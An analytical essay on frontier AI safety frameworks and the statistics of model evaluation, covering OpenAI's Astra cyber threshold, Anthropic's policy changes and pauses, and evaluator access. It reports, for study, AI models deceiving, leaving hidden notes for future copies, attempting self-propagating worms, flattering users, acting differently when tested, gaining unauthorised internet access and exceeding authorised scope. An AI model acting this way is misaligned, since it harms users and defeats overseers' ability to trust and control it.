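OpenAI released a version of a model that it had declared to be over its highest cybersecurity threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level of its safety framework, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first model at that level. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Two days later, OpenAI began to release a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

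Like Anthropic in 2025, OpenAI acted before it had a firm answer. The declaration was also easier to accept than the pause Anthropic feared, because OpenAI could restrict the dangerous functions and sell the rest. That fits the calculation above, although a single case can't confirm it. Other thresholds don't allow the same solution. A model speeds up AI research largely through the coding skill that customers pay for, and refusing certain requests gives much less protection if somebody steals the weights.

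The Critical threshold changed who could use which functions. Whether that was enough depends on how well the restrictions hold. The episode also does not show what finding, if any, would have led OpenAI to withhold the model altogether.

### How the companies' frameworks scored

By one measure, Anthropic and OpenAI have the most detailed frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

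On each criterion, a framework could score from 0 per cent, if it didn't mention the subject, to 100 per cent, if its treatment was exemplary. The wording "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked the results for consistency.

| Group of criteria | Median | Score from combining the companies' best clauses |
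|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

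Stelling and colleagues think higher scores are feasible now, because a company that copied the best clause on every subject would reach 54 per cent. Some company has been willing to write each clause, but that doesn't show that a single company could keep all of them at once. The scores also measure whether a commitment is on paper, so a company could raise its score by promising something it can't deliver. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not follow through, and that their criteria don't assess whether a process is well designed. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

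Anthropic's scores apply to version 2.2, the last before the rewrite. Version 3.0 would probably lose points for replacing requirements with goals but might gain some for its Risk Reports.

xAI's framework is a clearer case of a disappearing threshold. Its draft set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests, and the final framework, which followed in August, contained no such thresholds. Stelling and colleagues don't claim that one led to the other. But because the draft had been specific, outsiders could notice what was missing. Nobody could have noticed the removal of a promise to take "appropriate" measures.

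### When a realistic target becomes an empty one

When a programme cannot meet an objective, evaluators' standard remedy is to change either the resources or the objective. A job-training scheme that aimed to place 1,000 people but can place only 400 may reasonably lower its target, and those 400 will still be better off.

A safety threshold is different because the danger doesn't depend on the budget. Suppose engineers calculate that a town needs a flood wall five metres high, but the council can afford only three. The lower wall is worth building because it will stop most floods. But if the council calls three metres the safe height, residents will have no reason to move or to ask the national government for the rest of the money. The council should build what it can and keep publishing the five-metre figure.

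Anthropic's new policy takes roughly this approach. It sets out what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors, alongside what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. This table summarises version 3.0.

| What models can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve the ASL-3 safeguards | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
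| Help expert teams to make new weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Extend ASL-3 safeguards to more uses, and advise policymakers on specific threats | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's Level 4 |
| Carry out sabotage with lasting consequences | Describe the models, the monitoring and the risk in Risk Reports | A strong argument that AI systems will not do so |
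| Automate or greatly speed up research | Security research, central records of AI development, better red teaming and tests of the models' behaviour | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, malicious employees and the models' own goals |

Anthropic expects to meet both its own plan and the industry recommendation for known weapons and for sabotage. It states no such expectation for new weapons or automated research, where the potential harm is greatest. Listing the plan and the recommendation side by side makes this gap visible, and Anthropic says its Risk Reports will address it.

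Whether the company's own targets are meaningful depends on how it writes them. Karnofsky wants them to be "ambitious but achievable", and compares them to a five-kilometre race, which he runs faster when he tries to beat his personal record than when he tries to set a world record. The old policy had both kinds of goal. He believes that the goal of blocking attempts to get round the ASL-3 safeguards led Anthropic to do things it would not otherwise have done, because many teams had to change their work to meet it. The ASL-3 security standard was less successful, because staff read it in two ways. One reading required protection even against sophisticated employees with access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. He thinks the company probably met the weaker reading even without one of the main controls introduced to meet it.

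Anthropic now publishes its safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The goals are not binding, but the company publicly grades its own progress. One early goal was to launch ambitious research projects on security, which Anthropic had done by April 2026. A company can almost always launch a project once it decides to, so meeting this goal reveals little about security. Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals.

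Another goal was harder to meet. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a plan, set in February, for an internal method of finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as the combined participants in the company's bug bounty, which rewards people for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by the target date of 1 January 2027. It reported that it had reached the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September.

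This was a real target because it had a date and a comparison, and the company could have missed it. But outperforming the bounty hunters doesn't show that the safeguards would withstand an attack by a state, and Anthropic graded the result itself. Williams and Freund make a similar complaint about the policy as a whole. They suggest firmer commitments that would burden the company little, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level.

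The industry column could also become meaningless if no one has the authority to enforce it. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Williams and Freund reply that by this logic the company should do more to push for regulation. They also worry that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing anything like the roadmap. On balance, they still prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that nobody would have kept. This preference is fair as long as Anthropic keeps publishing the higher standard and doesn't lower it to match its plans.

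### A pause that no threshold required

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Of these revisions, Version 3.2 was the most useful for outside scrutiny because it allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic updated its roadmap and promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development, on the grounds that rules about releasing dangerous models might not be enough.

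Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that on 30 November Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January. The six-week delay was to give the company time to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect model weights. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the training delay as proactive rather than a response to a safety or security risk, so no threshold appears to have triggered it.

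The pause counts against critics who expected Anthropic never to accept a costly delay after dropping the pledge. It also weakens the claim that stronger security was out of reach, because the company found some of the missing resources by giving itself more time. But the pause lasted only six weeks, and Karnofsky thought that keeping out state-backed attackers might take years. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls even the best practices that Anthropic hopes others will copy "woefully inadequate", and objects that the company is still racing towards superintelligence while it sets the example.

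A voluntary pause also lasts only as long as the company wants it to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. Anthropic was willing in November, but the 14-day wait comes closer to a requirement, and it avoids the zone of ambiguity because anyone with access to the records can count the days. The wait is achievable, but it will be meaningful only if staff use the two weeks to test the model and someone has the authority to extend it when they find a problem.

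## How much can limited data show?

A 14-day wait leaves time for about one careful measurement. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring one model's time horizon usually takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 test runs should take about a day, but the software often breaks, some tasks need fixing, and several people check any success that looks like cheating.

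Evaluators may have too few repeated attempts, too few hard tasks, too little access to the model, or too little evidence that it behaves in use as it does in tests. Fixing one of these shortages does little for the others. For example, a thousand more attempts at easy tasks won't show the limits of the model's ability.

### Few trials

UK AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack on it has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10. Ten attempts per version are too few to show that the newer version is twice as good.

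If one version of a system succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts and another in 6 of 10, that isn't enough evidence to show that the second is better. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of success rates reasonably compatible with a result. The interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent for 3 successes in 10, and from about 26 to 88 per cent for 6 in 10. Overlapping intervals don't prove that the rates are the same, so it is better to compare the versions directly. If the versions were equally good and 9 of the 20 attempts succeeded, chance alone would make the two groups of ten differ by three or more successes about 37 per cent of the time.

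The newer version also did better on a second network, "Cooling Tower", finishing it in 3 of 10 attempts when the earlier version had never finished it. Even if the earlier version had failed ten out of ten attempts, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five. But two results in the same direction are stronger evidence than either alone, so the newer version is probably better, by an unknown amount. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30 and 60 per cent, UK AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so the comparison could use 8.4 billion tokens.

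Small samples can also leave comparisons between models unsettled. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, a result consistent with it being either much worse than the newer Mythos Preview or equally good.

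For some decisions, though, three successes are enough. Even one would show that a model could carry out the whole attack, and an attacker can try again. If the true success rate were 7 per cent, the bottom of the interval, ten independent attempts would have about an even chance of producing at least one success. A government deciding whether to warn companies with weak defences doesn't need to know whether the rate is 30 or 60 per cent.

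It takes far more data to show that something rarely happens. Suppose a model refuses every one of *n* dangerous requests. If it really fails at a rate *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that still gives a clean record at least 5 per cent of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

When *n* is large, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

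| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, the same claim requires about 47,000 trials in total.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a tester writes 300 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times. If the model's refusals have a correlation of 0.5 across wordings of the same scenario, the standard adjustment divides the number of trials by 1 + (99 × 0.5), or 50.5. The 30,000 trials then count as only about 594 independent trials, and if the model never fails, the test shows only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 200. Writing new scenarios would help more than running the old ones again, but it takes much longer.

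### Few hard tasks

METR estimates a time horizon by fitting an S-shaped curve to a model's results on tasks of different lengths. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length *t* at which the formula gives a success probability of one half, and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Failures on long tasks limit how large the estimate of *h* can be. If a model completes nearly all the long tasks, a much larger *h* fits the results almost as well.

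In the spring of 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were that long. If models' horizons double every four months, the interval covers nearly 11 months of progress. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The two intervals overlap so much that the time horizons alone can't show which model is better.

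When results are this uncertain, the choice of statistical method matters more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake. The correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent and changed those for older models less.

Running the same tasks more often helps only a little. METR gives a model six attempts at each task, but on some tasks the result is the same every time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Six attempts at each of five tasks therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of thirty tasks.

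UK AISI has a similar problem with its shorter cybersecurity tasks. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. If those six are a random sample of long tasks, then by the reasoning behind the rule of three, they show with 95 per cent confidence only that the model can complete more than about 61 per cent of such tasks. UK AISI reports the time horizon at 80 per cent success, and to show that rate at this length with the same confidence, it would need at least 14 tasks, all completed.

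AISI limits each attempt at its tasks to 2.5 million tokens because, without the limit, recent models succeed so often that it can't calculate a time horizon. The limit allows fair comparisons over time, but a real attacker wouldn't have to follow it, so the published horizons understate what the models can do.

The obvious remedy is to test models on longer tasks. METR added some in November 2026, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites figures from The Information showing that, on the new tasks, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures supersede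 the earlier estimate of "at least 16 hours" for the best models, but they are second-hand and come without an uncertainty interval.

Longer tasks also make it harder to compare AI systems with people. METR pays skilled people to do most tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For a task of several weeks, it would have to employ each person for weeks, and some would fail. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

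The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of that analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the trend up or down without changing its slope. Limited data may therefore be good enough for planning even when they are too poor to show whether a model has passed a threshold. If horizons double every four months, a 2.3-fold error changes the date at which models reach a given horizon by just under five months. A government preparing its defences could allow for that, while a developer whose safeguards depend on whether a model's horizon has passed 40 hours could easily reach the wrong answer.

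The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. If it did, the times for those tasks would be too short, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

### A trial that outlasted its models

Hong and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 153 participants to test whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. Of those with access to AI models from mid-2025, 5.2 per cent completed the whole sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without access. If the groups were about equal in size, four people completed the sequence with AI and five completed it without.

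There were too few successes to tell whether AI helped. A rough 95 per cent interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or nearly tripled it. The researchers would have needed about 640 novices to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent, and nearly 1,100 at the stricter standard of evidence that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims.

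Hong and colleagues got more information from the trial by combining its laboratory tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have made novices somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely. Calling such a result a measurement of "uplift" can mislead, because the word implies an improvement that has not been established.

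The trial is still useful evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models turned most novices into competent laboratory workers, since about 95 per cent of those with AI failed to finish. It is much less informative about late-2026 models. *Principles and Guidelines* advises readers to treat a single study as evidence about one configuration rather than AI in general.

An evaluator could try to check whether the old trial result applies to a new model by giving the old and new models the same quick biology tests. The result would probably still apply if the new model scored no higher, but it would no longer be reassuring if the new model scored much higher. By 2025, however, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so a new model could be far more helpful in a laboratory and gain only a few points. Evaluators would need to have harder quick tests before the next trial starts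 and include them in it.

### Limited access

Outside evaluators often can't make up these shortages because they don't control the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) notes that UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. It proposes three levels of access, which combine what evaluators can do with the model, what they know about it and how long they have.

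| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send requests and read the answers and reasoning, including from a version not trained to refuse | Subjects in the training data, system instructions, a list of safeguards and how well they work | At least 20 working days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also train the model further and see the probability of each word it might produce | Also how the developer ran its own tests and set up the model's tools | At least 20 working days | A large rise in ability |
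| AL3, "white-box" | Also inspect and change the model's internal calculations | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues intend the levels to match three standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it precisely. They based the levels on companies' public disclosures and accept that others could read the code differently.

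More access to a model can substitute for more attempts. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of picking the right answer to a multiple-choice question. An evaluator with black-box access who asks the question ten times would typically misestimate that chance by about 14 percentage points. An evaluator with grey-box access can read the 30 per cent directly. Grey-box access does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions, and it is much less useful for a 20-hour attack, where success depends on thousands of actions.

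Deeper access can also reveal faults and abilities that an evaluator would not find with any practical number of requests. A model may have a fault that appears only after one unusual phrase, which the evaluator is unlikely to guess. Training the model further may bring out an ability that ordinary requests miss, which gives a better estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve.

Developers have reasons to be careful about giving access. Someone who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out parts of its design, a leaked list of weaknesses would help attackers, and supervising outside evaluators takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues still think AL2 is clearly within reach, because a developer can keep the model on its own servers, limit what each evaluator sees and record what they do. At the time, outside evaluators had not tried white-box access on a closed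 commercial model, so its benefits there were predicted from work on models with published weights.

The value of deeper access also depends on how much time evaluators have, and vice versa. Evaluators with one week can't make much use of a detailed breakdown of the training data, and four more weeks of black-box access may not reveal a hidden fault.

METR had much more time for its study of whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks interviewing staff and examining internal test scores and data on how the company trains its models, with some restrictions on its access. METR found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. On one index of benchmark scores, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according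 to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In its overall judgement, METR allowed a wider range, from 1.3 to 3.

METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. If the pace rose by 90 per cent, AI accounts for about 72 percentage points of that, so AI alone multiplied the pace by about 1.7. For AI alone to have doubled the pace, the total increase would have to be a factor of about 2.25, which is well inside METR's range. METR also compared Anthropic with its own recent past, while the company's threshold refers to progress between 2018 and 2024. With eleven weeks of privileged access, METR produced a far better estimate than the share of code that Claude writes, but it still didn't settle whether the company had crossed its threshold.

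Readers have less evidence than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the 80 per cent figure. A second evaluator with the same access could check it without publishing the redacted evidence.

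### Behaviour in tests and in use

Even with unlimited attempts, hard tasks and full access, evaluators would still be measuring how a model performs on a test. UK AISI's simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results show that Mythos Preview could attack a small, weakly defended network after gaining access to it. Another thousand attempts on these networks wouldn't show whether it could attack a bank with a good security team. AISI plans to add defenders and monitoring, which would help more than running extra attempts.

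AI research now has some evidence from real work to compare with test results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied with the type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. So agents completed slightly fewer than half of the tasks that take a person a few hours, at a time when METR's tests suggested they had an even chance of completing tasks that take a week.

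Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer must be able to score them, and that the gap between benchmark-based forecasts and real work is growing. METR partly agrees, saying that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in its November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

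The comparison with OpenAI's figures needs care because OpenAI estimated both the length and the success of its tasks, many of which probably required knowledge of the company's own systems. Its researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Even so, success on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. Naam has a good case that a week-long time horizon doesn't mean a week of ordinary work, but this doesn't imply that progress in ordinary work is slow.

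If a model behaves differently because it detects a test, the results are biased, and running more trials doesn't reduce the bias. Suppose a model detects 90 per cent of test requests and never fails on those. If it completes 30,000 test requests without a failure, only 3,000 of them are informative, so the failure rate in ordinary use could be as high as 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If it detects every test, the record provides no information about ordinary use. This correction is hard to apply because nobody knows the true percentage for a given model.

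Charnock and colleagues suggest that giving outsiders full transcripts of a developer's tests could help them tell good behaviour from memorised answers or awareness of the test. Apollo Research had raised that concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception. Evidence from use after release is another check, but it comes too late to inform the release.

### Getting more from the same data

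Statisticians can reduce the need for new trials by pooling related results in a Bayesian model. Such a model starts with an estimate based on earlier or similar evidence and adjusts it as results arrive. Suppose results from similar networks suggest a success rate of about 50 per cent, and the evaluator counts this as five successes in ten attempts. Adding the first version's 3 successes in 10 gives 8 in 20, or 40 per cent, with an interval from about 20 to 62 per cent, compared with 7 to 65 per cent without pooling. The newer version's 6 in 10 becomes 11 in 20, or 55 per cent.

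Pooling requires assuming that the networks are alike. It has cut the gap between the two versions from 30 to 15 percentage points. That is sensible if the gap is mostly luck, but it would hide a real jump in ability, which a safety evaluator particularly wants to notice. Evaluators should publish the estimate with and without pooling, and say where the starting weight came from.

Item response models, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, deal with the choice of tasks. They give each model an ability and each task a difficulty on the same scale. In the simplest version, the chance of success is

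1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

Suppose model X solves 3 of 10 hard tasks with a difficulty of 2, and model Y solves 8 of 10 easy tasks with a difficulty of −1. The formula gives X an ability of about 1.15 and Y about 0.39, so X ranks higher despite its lower score. We would expect X to solve about 90 per cent of the easy tasks. This lets an evaluator compare models that were given different tests, or drop tasks that are far too easy or too hard for a new model.

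However, it can't make up for limited data. With ten tasks each, the standard error of the difference between X and Y is about 1, which is larger than the difference. The evaluator also needs results from many other models to estimate the difficulties. The simplest version assumes that one ability explains every score, so it fits badly if a model is much better at coding than at judging arguments. And if a model solves every task, its estimated ability has no upper limit, as with METR's time horizon.

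Programme evaluators have dealt with limited data by making a preliminary estimate before any larger study. In Wholey's rapid feedback evaluation, the evaluator spends a short time on existing records and a small amount of new data, gives managers an estimate, says how uncertain it is, and designs a larger study in case they need one. The nearest equivalent in AI is UK AISI's three tiers of testing, which range from a few days of automated tests to several weeks of red teaming.

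A team may stop testing too early because its first results are reassuring. If a model can complete an attack in 10 per cent of attempts, a team that stops after ten failures will miss this ability about 35 per cent of the time. The team could instead continue until the upper end of the confidence interval falls below the rate that matters, which for a 10 per cent rate takes about 30 failures in a row. A new model also has fewer records to draw on than a programme that has been running for years.

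Michael Bamberger, an evaluator of international development programmes, and his colleagues worked on what they called "shoestring evaluation", for studies short of money, time and data. They suggest saving money by dropping questions the client doesn't need answered, simplifying the design or using existing data, and saving time by preparing the instruments early or temporarily bringing in more staff. If nobody measured conditions before the programme began, the evaluator can reconstruct them from old records and interviews, and compare the two because people misremember. For each shortcut, the evaluator lists the errors it could have caused and looks for a cheap way to check for them.

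A team with two weeks to test a new model could drop tests whose results wouldn't change the decision, use the saved attempts on the hardest tasks, and have a few people read transcripts for faults that the scores don't show. The team would then need an explicit argument connecting the separate results, since a quick check for one weakness rarely covers another.

Reconstructing a baseline is harder with AI than with most programmes, because a developer can withdraw the old model. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of 33 earlier models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Developers could avoid this problem at little expense by keeping retired models open to evaluators, who could then run new tests on models whose real-world record is already known.

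## Do evaluation findings change what developers and governments do?

More data will help only if somebody acts on the findings. The organisers of a survey in 19th-century Boston tested a sample of pupils in several school subjects, but dropped the survey after two years because nobody used the results. Alkin and King (2016) treat it as an early recorded case of "nonuse" in *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use*. By the 1970s, so many evaluations of US federal programmes had also gone unused that researchers began to study what officials did with the reports they received.

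### What counts as using a finding

Instrumental use means that a finding changes a decision. Robert Rich, who studied federal officials, counted a case as instrumental only if the official could document how the information had been used for a particular decision or problem. In conceptual use, a finding changes how somebody understands an issue without leading to any action a researcher could identify. Carol Weiss's "enlightenment" is a form of conceptual use.

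Karin Knorr added symbolic use in 1977 and described two forms of it. Officials may announce an evaluation to signal that something is happening while they put off acting. More often, they publicly cite findings to support a decision they made for other reasons.

The boundaries between instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use depend on what people thought before they read the report. Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to approve a model. Under a rule Donald Pelz proposed in 1978, her use of the test results is instrumental if they persuade her to reject the model. If she had already decided to reject it and the results strengthen her belief, the use is conceptual. If she then quotes the results to win over a legislative committee, the use is symbolic. Outsiders seldom know what a regulator had decided beforehand, so they can easily misclassify the use.

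Patton writes in *Misuse* that Alkin distinguished how much people use an evaluation from whether they use it properly. People are right to ignore a badly done evaluation, but knowingly suppressing a sound one is misuse. Patton gives the example of officials who wanted to cut a popular programme's funding and set up more demanding evaluations to prove that it didn't work.

Public programmes rarely used evaluation findings directly to make decisions. In the 1987 address *Evaluation for Decisions*, Weiss said that evaluators had been writing for a "benevolent despot" who would read their results and put them into practice. But most decisions came out of bargaining among many people. Some had no identifiable moment of choice, because several offices took small steps until only one option was left. Even people with clear authority often couldn't say what they needed to know. School officials,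 for example, usually asked for test scores, whatever the decision was about.

Weiss reported that a single study rarely changed the programme it examined, though ideas from many studies reached policymakers through their staff, official commissions, the press and interest groups. Legislators could be more receptive to evidence from an interest group than from an impartial academic, because they knew what the group wanted. *An Evaluation Use Framework and Empirical Assessment* found a similar pattern in the agencies it studied. Most use was conceptual, few agencies carried out specific recommendations, and the agencies had little contact with the evaluators afterwards.

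An AI company is closer to Weiss's despot because a few executives can quickly stop a release. The public can also see whether they did. Instrumental use of evaluation findings should therefore be more common, and easier to spot, in AI companies than it was in the federal government.

### Testers' unease about GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before its launch said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured it.

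OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable numbers and relied on the numbers, which it later called "the wrong call". It released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring user feedback and its own data, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

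OpenAI launched the update on the basis of the trial with users, despite the testers' warning, so it made instrumental use of the weaker evidence. The trial was weak partly because it relied on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training signal based on the same kind of rating. OpenAI had partly trained the model to win approval, so the model was likely to do well in a trial that measured approval.

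The warning had more influence afterwards. Until then, the tests that could block a launch had mostly covered harm by malicious users, while tests for deception and made-up facts had mostly been used to track progress. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let problems with a model's behaviour or personality block a launch, even if user trials looked good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. The best proof that it kept this promise would be a launch it stopped because testers felt uneasy, but a company has little reason to announce such a decision.

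### Apollo's advice about Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early version of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo reported that the model engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. In some runs, the model fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself, or tried to write self-propagating worms. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the model wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe in this way. It still advised Anthropic not to deploy this version publicly or inside the company.

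Anthropic published this advice with its reply in the model's system card in May 2025. It called the increase over its previous model highly concerning and said its own staff had seen much the same behaviour. It attributed most of the problem to the early version's willingness to follow harmful instructions from whoever set it up. In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and it never used the ordinary instructions for a helpful assistant.

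Anthropic then released a later version for which it had no results on Apollo's tests. It ran similar scenarios itself and, based on the results, believed that the final model behaved roughly like other models already in use. Its account doesn't include the date of Apollo's advice, so readers can't tell how quickly the company responded. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* found it strange that Anthropic received such advice and didn't hire Apollo again for the final version, but thought that companies that neither admit nor reduce such risks were far worse.

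Anthropic followed the advice in a narrow sense, since the model it sold was not the version Apollo had tested. It is less clear whether Apollo's report changed what Anthropic did. If Anthropic corrected the fault because of the report, the use was instrumental. If its staff had already decided to correct it, the report only confirmed their view, which Pelz would call conceptual use. The lack of a retest matters either way, because a correction that works in Anthropic's scenarios may not work in Apollo's.

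### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI changed its plans at least five times between July and September 2026 after learning something worrying about its own models.

| When | What OpenAI learned | Where the evidence came from | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | A model for very long tasks failed in new ways | Limited use by staff | Paused access to the model |
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities | Internal tests and expert assessments | Slowed work on Astra and its release |
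| August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Astra might be over the threshold | An incident that began in a test, and internal tests | Paused some training for two weeks |
| September | A research model had gained limited internet access | An incident during training | Paused training of its most capable models until 1 October |
| Late September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Internal tests | Shelved the release planned for October |

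The July case began in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that the company's tests before deployment had missed these failures, and that the company used the failures to build new tests. Evaluators learned about the failures from use, although a release test is supposed to find them beforehand.

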